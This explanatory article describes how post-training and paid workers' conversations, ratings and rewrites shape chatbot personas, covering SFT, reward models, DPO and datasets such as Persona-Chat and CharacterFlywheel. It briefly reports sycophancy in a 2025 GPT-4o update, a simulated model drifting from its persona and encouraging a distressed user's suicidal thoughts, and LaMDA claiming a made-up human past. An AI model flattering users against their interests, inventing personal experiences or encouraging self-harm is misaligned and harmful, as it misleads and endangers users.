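# How paid workers' conversations and ratings shape the characters of chatbots

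## What post-training is and where a chatbot's character comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. Developers build these models in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text that includes books, news articles, code and web forums. Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, and it turns the text predictor into a chatbot.

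A chatbot's persona is the stable traits, tone and self-description it shows in conversation. It develops largely in post-training, from example conversations, ratings and corrections. Paid workers supply many of these by writing replies for the model to imitate, picking the better of two replies it has generated, and fixing bad ones, usually following the developer's written instructions.

### A text predictor can write in any voice

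A base model is a model that has only been pre-trained. If somebody types "I failed my exam" into one, it continues the words as the opening of a document, in the way such documents tend to continue, because nothing in pre-training marks them as a message that needs an answer. The result might be a diary ("and I still haven't told my mother"), a forum thread ("same, that professor is a joke") or a grammar exercise ("I had failed my exam. I will have failed my exam."), all of which are good predictions.

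Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a real example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's base model GPT-3 might well produce similar requests, about climate change or the big bang, instead of an explanation.

Predicting text forces a model to represent people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. From a corpus of novels, interviews and arguments, the model learns to represent a huge number of possible speakers, and pre-training doesn't make any one of them the default.

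Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, so if the other player asks it to regenerate the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits the answers just as well. They argue that character works the same way, with many speakers compatible with the text at first and fewer as the conversation goes on. They conclude that a base model has no authentic voice underneath the roles.

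A developer can make a crude chatbot from a base model without further training by placing the user's message inside a script. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt made of fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully. After such a prompt, the most likely continuation of "I failed my exam" is a reply such as "I'm sorry to hear that. Which exam was it?", because a helpful character in a transcript would answer that way. However, Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot built by prompting alone is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text, and the forum post *Alignment fine tuning is character writing* adds that a base model given only a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes.

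### What each stage does to the reply

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. A worker receives the message "I failed my exam" and writes a demonstration, a reply for the model to imitate: "I'm sorry, that's a rotten result to get. Do you know yet whether you can resit? Tell me the subject and we can look at what went wrong." Training then adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the demonstration in turn. One example changes little, but after training on thousands of them, covering all sorts of messages, the model ordinarily replies in the same register, even to messages that no worker has answered. It almost never continues a message as a diary entry or a grammar exercise.

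The next stage collects preference comparisons, in which the model generates two replies to the same message and a worker judges which is better. In response to a message about a failed exam, one reply might say, "I'm sorry. Do you want to talk about it, or go straight to planning the resit?" The other might open with "Exam failure is common" and list seven study strategies. Many workers would pick the first, but instructions that emphasise completeness could lead them to choose the list. Meta also had its workers grade how much better the preferred reply was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company kept the clear preferences for training and discarded pairs of similar quality.

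No company can pay people to judge every reply a chatbot might give. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any reply. *Llama 2* (2023), also from Meta, describes how the reward model learns patterns in the workers' preferences and can then automate their decisions. It can score "One bad exam doesn't make you stupid" even though no worker has read that sentence. If the workers tended to prefer comforting replies, such replies will score well, including some that are untrue.

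In reinforcement learning (RL), the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the answer about the failed exam shifts towards whatever scores best, perhaps sympathy first, then one question, then an offer to plan the resit. The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and RL is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training can also reward things other than learned preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the considerations, and the company says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour at the end of training.

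Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, making the reply that opens with a question more likely relative to the list of strategies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that training compares the chatbot throughout with a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage, to keep the chatbot from straying too far. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. It did not establish how well a chatbot trained this way handles messages unlike those in its training data.

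Developers combine these methods and repeat them. A reward model learns from the replies of one version of a chatbot. While developing *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers found that the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when a newer version writes differently, so they collected new comparisons before each round.

The best-known early use of the full sequence is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, for which OpenAI hired about 40 people. SFT used about 13,000 prompts (messages to the model), the reward model used 33,000, and RL used 31,000, which needed no human labels. The workers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the replies of a smaller InstructGPT model, which had less than a hundredth of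 the full-sized GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), to GPT-3's.

All this took less than 2% as much computing power and data as pre-training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), though the share may be quite different for current models. To explain how so little material can change a model's manner so much, Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already produce after pre-training, rather than building one from nothing. They are unsure how complete this account is. Some people suspect that the network has aims of its own behind the character, which they treat as an open question.

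### Demonstrations, judgements and rewrites

When workers write demonstrations, they show the model what to write, so their own phrasing, warmth and length carry into training. When they judge responses, they only rank what the model has already written. Their rankings can make a habit more or less common, but cannot show the model a better sentence than it has generated itself.

Workers can also rewrite a chatbot's reply, and the new text can serve as a demonstration or as the winner in a comparison. Given the seven study strategies, for example, a worker might cut six and add a sympathetic first line. Some of the preference data for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* includes an edited reply, ranked above the chosen one, which is ranked above the rejected one.

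### One default persona or many characters

A general chatbot needs one persona that appears whenever nobody has asked for another. This is the assistant persona, and most published work on post-training is about it. A character model has a different job. Companion and role-play apps need a model that can play many characters, each defined by a character description: a text that gives a name, traits and instructions, and sometimes sample lines. An invented one might read:

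> Name: Bea Holloway. Traits: retired athletics coach, 68, blunt, loyal, impatient with self-pity. Instructions: Use short sentences. Never flatter. End by asking what the person will do tomorrow. Sample line: "You hit a hurdle. That's what they're for."

Bea might answer "I failed my exam" with "So you failed. Which part? And what are you doing about it tomorrow?" Most people would call that curt if a general assistant said it, but the gentle reply of the SFT stage would be a mistake for Bea. A worker can only judge a character model's reply by checking it against the character's description, and what matters is steerability, how reliably the model follows that description.

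*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained such a model for characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Workers saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest replies. In a separate exercise on steerability, they mildly provoked the character, tagged replies that broke the description, and wrote a new reply if both candidates failed. Each cycle of improvement combined SFT, DPO and RL. Across 15 versions, the model's rate of following instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. These are Meta's own measurements, and steerability was only one target. The main goal was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much, whereas developers want accuracy and helpfulness from an assistant.

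General assistants can play other characters, but they often keep traits of their default one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles and compared the patterns of activity inside the networks. The roles differed most in how close they lay to the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers near it and ghosts and bards far from it. A model told to be a lawyer would often take on the work but still introduce itself as a language model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) similarly finds that personas a model adopts on request keep much of the assistant's core, while characters in stories it writes lack it. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "role-play all the way down" with base models in mind. It needs qualifying after post-training, because one role has become the default and influences many of the others. It is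 less clear whether this holds for a model built for characters from the start, since Lu and colleagues tested general assistants.

### Trained character and prompted character

An assistant's politeness comes from training, while Bea's bluntness comes from a prompt. Training changes the model's parameters, so a trained trait is present in every conversation until the developer releases another version. A prompted trait comes from text that the model reads at the time of use. The company running a chatbot normally puts a character description in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Users can also prompt traits themselves, for example by typing "be brutally honest with me".

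In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly softened much of the effect. To remove the trained trait, however, it had to put back the previous version of the model. It began doing so on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

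Developers can also train a chatbot's personality directly. *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, uses the term "character training" for the part of post-training that changes the manner of a reply but not its content. For example, it affects whether the chatbot jokes when telling the student if they can resit in August, but not the answer itself.

Neither route fixes a persona completely. A prompt is short, and a long conversation can extend or override it. Training sets a default, but a model can still drift from it. Lu and colleagues describe post-training as only loosely tethering a model to its persona, and they found that emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature often caused drift. In one of their simulations, a model talking with a distressed user moved steadily away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal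 thoughts.

### The people behind the data

A crowdworker takes paid tasks one by one through an open online platform. A contractor joins a particular project, usually after screening and often for an hourly wage. A data vendor is a company that recruits and manages workers and sells their work to AI developers. People often use "crowdworker" for all three, which hides differences in how workers are selected, paid and supervised.

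Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose their 40 workers, whom they called contractors. OpenAI found them through Scale AI, a data vendor, and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. According to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), thousands of people rate and moderate the output of Gemini and other Google products under contract with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi.

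Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their workers and themselves, and not to human values in general. They also tested the model on workers who had produced none of the training data, and these workers preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original workers did. This is some evidence that the model had not learned only the original workers' tastes, though the new workers came from the same two suppliers. The researchers also influenced the workers' choices through written instructions, comments on specific examples and informal conversations.

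A chatbot's character thus depends on the instructions developers write and how workers apply them. The workers' conversations and ratings become data, which provides the training signal that shapes the persona users meet.

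## Conversations written by paid people

To train a character model by SFT, a developer first needs people to produce conversations in which one party stays in character. Two workers can each play a persona, or one can play the character while the other talks as an ordinary user. One person can also write both sides, and some companies record people talking or improvising scenes. These methods differ in cost, in how natural the conversations sound, and in whose habits the model picks up.

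### Two workers, each with a persona

The method goes back to Persona-Chat, a collection of English small talk. Many chatbots of the time learned from film subtitles or tweets by many different speakers, so they had no consistent personality. To fix this, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues hired crowdworkers through the open platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to write conversations (*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, 2018).

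One group of workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, with instructions not to use real personal details. Another group reworded the personas, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each an original persona that the other could not see, and asked them to get to know each other. Each person wrote at least six to eight messages of up to 15 words. This produced 10,907 conversations containing 162,064 messages.

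In one of these conversations, a skier who hates Mexican food and likes Cheetos meets an artist with four children. The artist mentions her children and *Game of Thrones* in her second message, and the skier mentions Cheetos. Neither brings up another line in the skier's persona, "My wife does not like me anymore".

Some workers copied sentences from the persona into the chat, so the researchers wrote software that rejected such messages. In an early trial, workers talked about themselves too much, so the researchers instructed them to ask questions as well as answer them. The researchers also paid a bonus for good conversations.

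The researchers then had workers chat with various models, without telling them that their partner was a machine, and rate how engaging the partner was on a five-point scale. Models trained on Persona-Chat scored between 3.1 and 3.9, while those trained on tweets or subtitles scored about 2. Human partners scored 4.25. At least for small talk, then, conversations written by paid workers were much better training material than a larger amount of text from elsewhere.

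The personas had a more mixed effect. After chatting with one of the better models, workers correctly picked its persona from two options 81% of the time, compared with 59% when the model had no persona to read. However, the model scored lower for engagement with a persona (3.50) than without one (3.88). The ratings varied widely, so the drop may not mean much, but the study provides no evidence that a persona alone makes a chatbot more engaging. Zhang and colleagues also noted that a model trained on their data mostly learns how strangers begin a conversation.

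*ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) kept the format of Persona-Chat but avoided open platforms, because workers there are often anonymous and the quality of their work is hard to ensure. An outsourcing contractor supplied 40 workers who had passed a qualification check. It explained each task to them individually, checked that they had understood, and gave no further tasks to those who did poor work. The personas were longer than in Persona-Chat. In one conversation, a 46-year-old rancher who once won a relay race meets a 25-year-old bodyguard and asks whom she works for. She says she can't tell him. Her persona doesn't mention secrecy, but the answer suits her job.

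Wakaki and colleagues did not give the same task to workers on an open platform, so it is unclear how much the screening helped. They mainly wanted to test automatic ways of scoring dialogue, and most of ComperDial's text comes from machines. They took 15 of the human conversations and had 97 chatbots and two more people each reply at seven points, which gave 10,395 replies. Six trained assistants then scored the replies.

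A chatbot that wrote long, informative replies averaged 3.76 out of 5 when the assistants scored each reply separately, but only 3.00 when they judged whole conversations. Another chatbot's average rose from 2.86 for separate replies to 3.67 for whole conversations. A reply can be good on its own but tiresome after six others like it, and anyone who checks demonstrations one message at a time will miss this.

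### One worker as the character, another as the user

People who open a companion app usually have no persona of their own to act out, and many expect the character to carry the conversation. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *When Crowd Meets Persona*, designed a Korean dataset around this imbalance. Twenty people applied to play characters. The researchers interviewed applicants to test whether they could keep a conversation going, show empathy and talk about themselves naturally, then chose 11, whom they called actors. Each actor played one character for the whole project. The characters included Hungry Sloth, a cheerful night owl who reads fantasy novels and will befriend anyone with food, and a librarian who dislikes reading.

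Crowdworkers played the users. They picked a character from a list of profiles and wrote first, and the actor had to respond. A complete conversation had at least 15 turns, each made up of one contribution from each side. Crowdworkers received about $1.20 per conversation, provided they completed five and filled in a survey after each. They could continue for up to 15 more turns, at $0.40 for every five extra turns.

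The actor had to announce at least three times per conversation that some hours or days had passed. This let the two people imitate a longer acquaintance without waiting, and it let actors leave a stale topic. Some users ignored these jumps in time.

Crowdworkers could quit, and actors could end a conversation that had become tiring or unsettling. A moderator from the crowdsourcing company could read the chats and penalise offensive users. The moderator also looked after the actors, asked them at the start of each week how they were, and compared the process to a psychiatric consultation.

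The actors needed this support. Several complained of users who asked one question after another, which made one actor feel inspected. Some users were rude and others were so gloomy that the actors did not know how to respond, and an actor playing a friendly character could hardly show irritation. The number of simultaneous chats was also a burden. At first, each actor had to complete a quota of conversations in a fixed period. The moderator remembered the quota as 600, while the written plan gives a target of about 300 for each actor. After complaints about the pressure, the company paid them per conversation instead.

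Cho and colleagues analysed 1,658 surveys and found almost no relation between how much fun the actor and the user had in the same conversation. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A developer who keeps only the conversations that users enjoyed may keep many that the actors did not. Actors found conversations with time jumps slightly less natural, while users found them slightly more natural. In a pilot with 20 conversations, the researchers found that a consistent, striking character was not necessarily likeable. Users preferred characters who showed empathy and balanced talking about themselves with asking questions.

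### Single writers and mixed sources

When one person writes both sides of a conversation, nobody has to wait for a partner or put up with a rude one. But the writer knows what the character will answer before the user has asked, and the invented user rarely misunderstands, changes the subject or keeps asking "what are you doing right now?" Cho and colleagues' actors hated messages like that, but a companion chatbot will receive many of them and needs examples of how to respond. The researchers considered self-play, in which a single party generates the whole exchange, but decided against it because they expected limited content and unnatural language.

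Novels and many scripts also have a single author who writes both speakers' lines. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used them as one of four sources for a family of Chinese character models. Workers extracted the dialogue by hand because software had trouble with scenes that had several speakers, gestures or a setting described pages earlier. The workers also wrote a profile of each speaker.

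The researchers also collected conversations by pairing crowdworkers, as Cho and colleagues did. One worker chose a familiar character, looked up the facts in an online encyclopedia and filled in a profile. The other played either a user or somebody the character knew. The profiles covered facts such as occupation, family and achievements, and behaviour such as catchphrases, dialect and whether the character was gentle or cold. The team released 1,034 of these conversations, which covered 250 characters and averaged nearly 16 rounds.

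GPT-4 wrote a third set, but its Chinese sounded like formal written prose, so workers made it more colloquial. Once a first version of the model was running, users talked to characters they had designed and corrected any reply they disliked until it satisfied them. These corrections became new demonstrations. Inspectors checked the material from every source and sent weak passages back for repair.

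Ten people then talked to the finished models and their competitors for at least 20 turns per conversation and scored them from 1 to 5. The largest CharacterGLM scored 4.21 overall and GPT-4 scored 4.15, which is practically a tie with so few judges. The judges found CharacterGLM more engaging (4.23 against 3.97), but it broke character in 8.0% of its replies, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4. In separate direct comparisons with GPT-4, CharacterGLM won 55% and lost 41% when it played romantic characters, but did slightly worse in the other three categories.

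Smaller CharacterGLM models scored only 3.08 and 3.33 overall, so good conversations cannot make up for a weak base model. Because these comparisons are between whole models, they cannot show which of the four sources contributed most.

### Recorded speech and improvised scenes

A voice chatbot can learn from the pitch, pauses, laughter and overlapping talk in recorded speech. Typed role-play lacks these, but a text model couldn't use them anyway, because it receives only a transcript, in which a sarcastic "great" looks the same as a sincere one. Recordings and typed role-play are therefore useful for different models.

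Companies have collected conversations for this purpose for decades. Cho and colleagues describe Switchboard, which dates from 1992, as an early example. It contains 2,500 telephone conversations on set topics among 500 speakers from around the United States. Texas Instruments recorded the conversations, and the transcripts give the timing of each word. Cho and colleagues consider the collection somewhat outdated and warn of possible privacy and licensing problems.

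More recently, companies have started to look for performers. In March 2026, Handshake AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, was advertising for people with experience in acting, improvisation or sketch comedy. According to heise online's *Actors to train AI in emotions*, they would improvise scenes and dialogue in online sessions, and had to be able to switch between emotions in a way that "feels authentic and human". Winsome Marketing's *AI Companies Hire Improv Actors to Train Models on Human Expression* adds that the performers work on video with strangers and earn an average of $74 an hour, though this figure is second-hand, from a marketing blog, and so only a rough guide. Another company, Babel Audio, pays strangers to hold conversations with each other.

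Improvisers are an obvious choice if a company wants emotion without a script. They are used to accepting what a partner says and adding to it, a rule they call "yes, and". Researchers at the University of Southern California had already tried to teach this rule to a chatbot using text. Their SPOLIN collection contains over 68,000 pairs of lines in which the second accepts and builds on the first, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. Such pairs can teach a model to go along with a user's idea, but not to remain the same person for 20 turns. A recording of two strangers does not teach that either, unless one of them is playing a character from a description.

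### From a conversation to training examples

SFT raises the probability of the worker's words by reducing a number called the loss:

> L = − Σ log P(w | D, H)

In this formula, w is a word in one of the character's replies, D is the character description, and H is the conversation history before w, including the earlier words of the same reply. P is the probability the model gives to w. The sum runs over every word in the character's replies. (Models work with fragments of words, but whole words are easier to follow.) The logarithm of a probability is zero if the model is certain and negative otherwise, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number that shrinks as the predictions improve.

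The history includes the user's words because the model needs them to answer. Those words are never w, so training does not teach the model to write them.

Take Bea Holloway, the blunt coach who has to end by asking about tomorrow. A user writes, "I skipped my run today." The worker who plays Bea answers, "Again. When are you going tomorrow?" The user objects that it might rain, and Bea replies, "Then you'll get wet, love. What time tomorrow?" These four turns make two training examples:

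| Example | What the model reads first | Words that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bea's description and the user's first message | "Again. When are you going tomorrow?" |
| 2 | Bea's description and the first three turns | "Then you'll get wet, love. What time tomorrow?" |

Software can process the whole conversation at once and skip the user's words when it adds up the loss. Otherwise, the model would also learn to write the user's lines. Cho and colleagues had a related problem when they gave a large Korean model the opening of a chat with Hungry Sloth and let it continue without further training. The model wrote both parts, and the user's lines were more substantial than the Sloth's. In a dataset like Persona-Chat, where both speakers have a persona, the same four turns can provide four examples, because either speaker can be treated as the character.

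In the second training example, the history contains a reply written by a skilled worker, but a deployed model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. The corrected chats that Zhou and colleagues collected help with this, because users repaired the model's replies mid-conversation.

Zhang and colleagues trained one of their models with essentially this loss, placing the persona before the conversation. They reported perplexity, which converts the average loss per word into a number of choices. A perplexity of 38 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as for a choice among 38 equally likely words. Adding the persona made this model slightly worse, raising its perplexity from 38.1 to 40.5. A second model, which stored each persona sentence separately and could look up the relevant one, improved from 38.1 to 34.5, but with reworded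 personas it scored 38.2. Its gain had come mainly from matching words shared by the persona and the reply, and much less from inferring what sort of person would say them. These networks were tiny by current standards, but rewording the personas is still a good test for any character model.

### The loss rewards the writer's habits too

Nothing in Bea's description tells her to call people "love". The worker simply writes that way. Suppose that the model, before training on this reply, gives its words the following probabilities (the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones):

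| | Then | you'll | get | wet | love | What | time | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Contribution to the loss | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The total loss is 12.2. The closing question, which the description does ask for, contributes 3.7. The single word "love" contributes 4.6, because the model gave it a probability of only 0.01. If training raises that probability to 0.20, the loss falls by 3.0, compared with 3.7 for predicting the entire question perfectly. The formula treats intended traits and personal quirks the same way, and an unusual quirk can have the larger effect.

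A worker's habit would hardly affect the model if it appeared in only one conversation. But if the same worker plays a Viking, a wizard and a shy student, and calls people "love" as all three, the model can lower its loss by using the word whichever character it plays. The same is true of the worker's sentence length, spelling, jokes and way of handling bad news.

The rules of the task also shape a chatbot's character. A model trained on Persona-Chat will pick up the short messages, which were limited to 15 words, and the frequent questions that the researchers asked workers to include. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing the partner's persona did little to help predict a speaker's next message, because most people talked about themselves. They thought that asking workers to focus on the other person would probably change this.

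Writers can put much of themselves into a character. Three of the four actors Cho and colleagues interviewed said their character overlapped with their own personality by roughly 50% to 60%. The moderator recommended some overlap, having found it harder to support actors whose character was nothing like them. When a user asked one actor about going for a walk, the actor took a real one to avoid deceiving anybody. The actor's reply was then true, but a model that learns to reproduce it will describe a walk it never took, and may claim a human life in other conversations too.

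The actors also had to keep only the facts in their profile constant, so they could tell one user about a trip and never mention it to the next. In the resulting training data, the same description is followed by different life stories. A model trained on this data best lowers its loss by spreading probability across many plausible stories, so it learns to make up details that fit the character. This is useful in a role-play app, but the model may contradict itself when a user returns the next day and asks about the trip.

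A small team of writers gives a model strong and recognisable habits because each person writes a large share of the text. When thousands of crowdworkers write it, their individual quirks partly cancel out. The result still reflects the writers, but it may be rather bland.

### Why many characters are expensive

A character model has to play characters that nobody played during data collection, so the demonstrations need to show that replies depend on the description. If every coach in the data is blunt, a model can predict the coaches' lines while ignoring the word "blunt" in their descriptions, and it will then be blunt even when asked to play a gentle coach. The data therefore needs gentle coaches and blunt librarians too. Twenty occupations, 20 temperaments and 20 ways of speaking make 8,000 combinations. A model can generalise from a fraction of them, but workers still have to supply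 that fraction, and each new character needs a profile and someone who can play it consistently.

The datasets strike different balances between the number of characters and the amount of conversation with each. Cho and colleagues aimed for about 300 conversations with each of 11 characters, from which a model can learn how one person reacts to hundreds of strangers but little about how characters differ. Persona-Chat has an average of about 19 short conversations per persona. The part of CharacterGLM's role-play data that Zhou and colleagues released has about four conversations per character, though they are longer.

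At the rates Cho and colleagues paid, 300 conversations cost at least $360 for the users' side alone. Collecting 300 conversations for each of 1,000 characters would cost at least $360,000, not including pay for the actors, the moderator or the people who check the text. Playing in pairs also doubles the labour, even though only the character's half counts towards the loss.

Reusing conversations can save money. Zhou and colleagues had workers turn each profile into a readable description, then had the model Claude 2 summarise, paraphrase and restyle it. They could put each version before the same conversation, which multiplied the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. One of their models had to pick the real next message out of 20. Training it on reworded personas instead of the originals raised its success rate from 47% to 51% in tests with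 the original personas and from 30% to 35% in tests with reworded ones.

Rewording a character's description teaches a model to recognise the same person in different words, but it doesn't give Bea any lines beyond those a worker wrote for her. To get new lines, a developer can pay for more role-play, have another model write the dialogue, or let people talk to an early version of the chatbot and pay them only to judge and correct its replies.

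## Rating and rewriting replies

Paying people to judge and correct a chatbot's replies becomes practical once it can hold a passable conversation.

### Yes-or-no labels for LaMDA

Google took this approach with LaMDA, an early family of dialogue models. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA* how crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model about anything they liked. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. A reply earned each label if at least three of the five said yes.

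Each question screens out some replies that pass the previous one. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" makes sense 70% of the time. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" makes sense, but it would fit many other remarks. "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" is sensible and specific but useless. The instructions defined an interesting reply as one that would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that was insightful, unexpected or witty. Workers who were unsure had to answer no.

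For the safety ratings, Google employees and crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations with the model. Some chatted naturally, some raised a sensitive topic, and some tried to provoke it. Three workers then checked each reply against rules that forbade medical advice, slurs and conspiracy theories, among other things. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation. About 41,800 of the roughly 48,000 replies passed.

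Workers also rewrote replies, using a search tool to check and correct the model's factual claims. They left alone whatever the model said about the persona it was improvising, such as "I baked three cakes last week". The corrections therefore taught the model to check facts about the world but not its claims about itself. When someone asked the finished model whether it had ever bullied anyone, it described insulting a girl's hair in first grade.

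LaMDA did not use RL. Instead, the model learned to predict the labels that workers would give. Before answering a user, it generated several candidate replies, dropped those that it predicted to be unsafe, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum:

> score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

For example, a plain reply with made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4, which beats the 3.3 of a livelier reply with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Workers supplied the labels, but the researchers chose the weights, and different weights could have produced a more entertaining and less coherent chatbot. The researchers also ran the predictors over 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue and trained the model on 800,000 that scored well.

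The finished model's replies were more interesting than those of crowdworkers who had been told to be interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a weak comparison, since the workers had little training and no extra pay for wit. The labels did not cover whether a reply suited a character, and training on them had less effect on role-play. When the model played Mount Everest, 91% of its messages fitted the role, up from 85% before this training, while the share of helpful messages rose from 18% to 65%.

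### From choices to scores

Yes-or-no labels don't show which of two approved replies is better, so later developers mostly turned to preference comparisons. The standard method comes from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues had workers rank four to nine replies at a time, because a single ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

To learn from a pair, the reward model gives each reply a score and converts the difference into a probability. The method comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

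> P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))
>
> L = − log P

Here a is the score of the reply the worker chose, b is the score of the rejected one, and e is about 2.718. P is the model's estimate of how likely a worker was to make that choice, and L is the loss that training reduces.

A user tells Bea Holloway, the blunt coach, "I skipped my run again." The reward model scores "Again. What time tomorrow?" at 1.2 and "Rest days matter too, you're doing great!" at 0.4. From the gap of 0.8, the model predicts a 69% probability that a worker will choose the first reply. The loss is about 0.37 if the worker chooses the first reply and 1.17 if the worker chooses the second. In the second case, training changes the scores much more, and in the opposite direction.

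| Score of chosen reply minus score of rejected reply | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 |

The formula uses only the gap between two replies' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the formula doesn't make scores comparable across conversations.

The gap also reflects how many workers agree, which is different from how much better a reply is. If seven workers in ten choose the first reply, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.85. If they split evenly, the best gap is zero, whether both replies are equally dull or half the workers love Bea's bluntness and the other half can't stand it. A reward model trained this way therefore cannot record that a reply divides opinion.

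### How Meta's workers judge a character

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Nie and colleagues published in March 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of such ratings. Meta released the first of the 15 model versions internally in March 2024 and the last in March 2025, so the models are old by current standards. The public launch came in July 2024, after version 7. The researchers worked for Meta, and outsiders cannot repeat their main tests because they depend on the company's own users.

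Each cycle began with conversations from users and from data vendors, researchers and content specialists who chatted with the newest version on an internal site. Software removed material that failed privacy and safety checks, then thinned out near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% had to be first exchanges, because first impressions matter.

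Workers judged this material in two ways. In static annotation, a worker read an existing conversation and judged the last reply or replies. In interactive annotation, the worker chatted with the character and judged its replies after every turn. Static annotation covers conversations that real users chose to have, but the worker doesn't take part in them. Workers who chat with the character themselves notice when it becomes repetitive, but they are paid to have these conversations.

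In both cases, the worker might choose the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about quality, or rewrite a poor reply according to written guidelines. The questions changed as new faults appeared, but workers always had to say whether the character had refused a harmless request and whether the reply was templated, meaning that it used a recurring phrase or pattern.

The second reply in a pair came from another model or from a model that rewrote the first reply under instructions from experts. Meta then discarded pairs that differed too much in length or in the number of emojis. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to favor longer replies regardless of their content.

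In the separate steerability task, workers saw the character's traits and instructions highlighted on screen. To provoke Bea, a worker might plead, "Just tell me you're proud of me." If both candidate replies gushed, the worker would tag them and write a reply such as "Proud of what? You ran once. What time tomorrow?"

This task is worth keeping separate from choosing the more engaging reply. Many people would enjoy hearing that Bea is proud of them, so a worker who looks only for engagement might reward her for breaking character. Nie and colleagues conclude from their results that the two aims need not conflict, but those results are averages over many characters, and the aims could still conflict for the severe ones.

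### Two reward models, and what users do

Meta trained two kinds of reward model on the comparisons, both from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The pointwise model uses the Bradley-Terry loss and scores each reply on its own. The pairwise model takes both replies together and predicts which one a worker would choose. Meta used the pointwise model for RL, which needs a score for a single reply, and used both models to compare a new version of the chatbot with the old one. A chatbot that has learned to exploit weaknesses in the pointwise model may still do poorly when judged by the pairwise one.

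Users also leave evidence of what they like, and it costs nothing to collect. Meta trained further models, mostly smaller ones, to predict five kinds of behaviour:

| User signal | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Continue | Sends another message within 10 minutes |
| Love | Reacts to the last reply with a "love" emoji |
| Thumbs up | Reacts with a thumbs up |
| Thumbs down | Reacts with a thumbs down |
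| Feedback | Writes a comment about the reply |

In a small study, the predictions for "continue" and "thumbs up" largely agreed with the reward model trained on workers' choices. However, the researchers judged user signals unsuitable for direct use in RL, because users press these buttons for reasons that have little to do with the reply.

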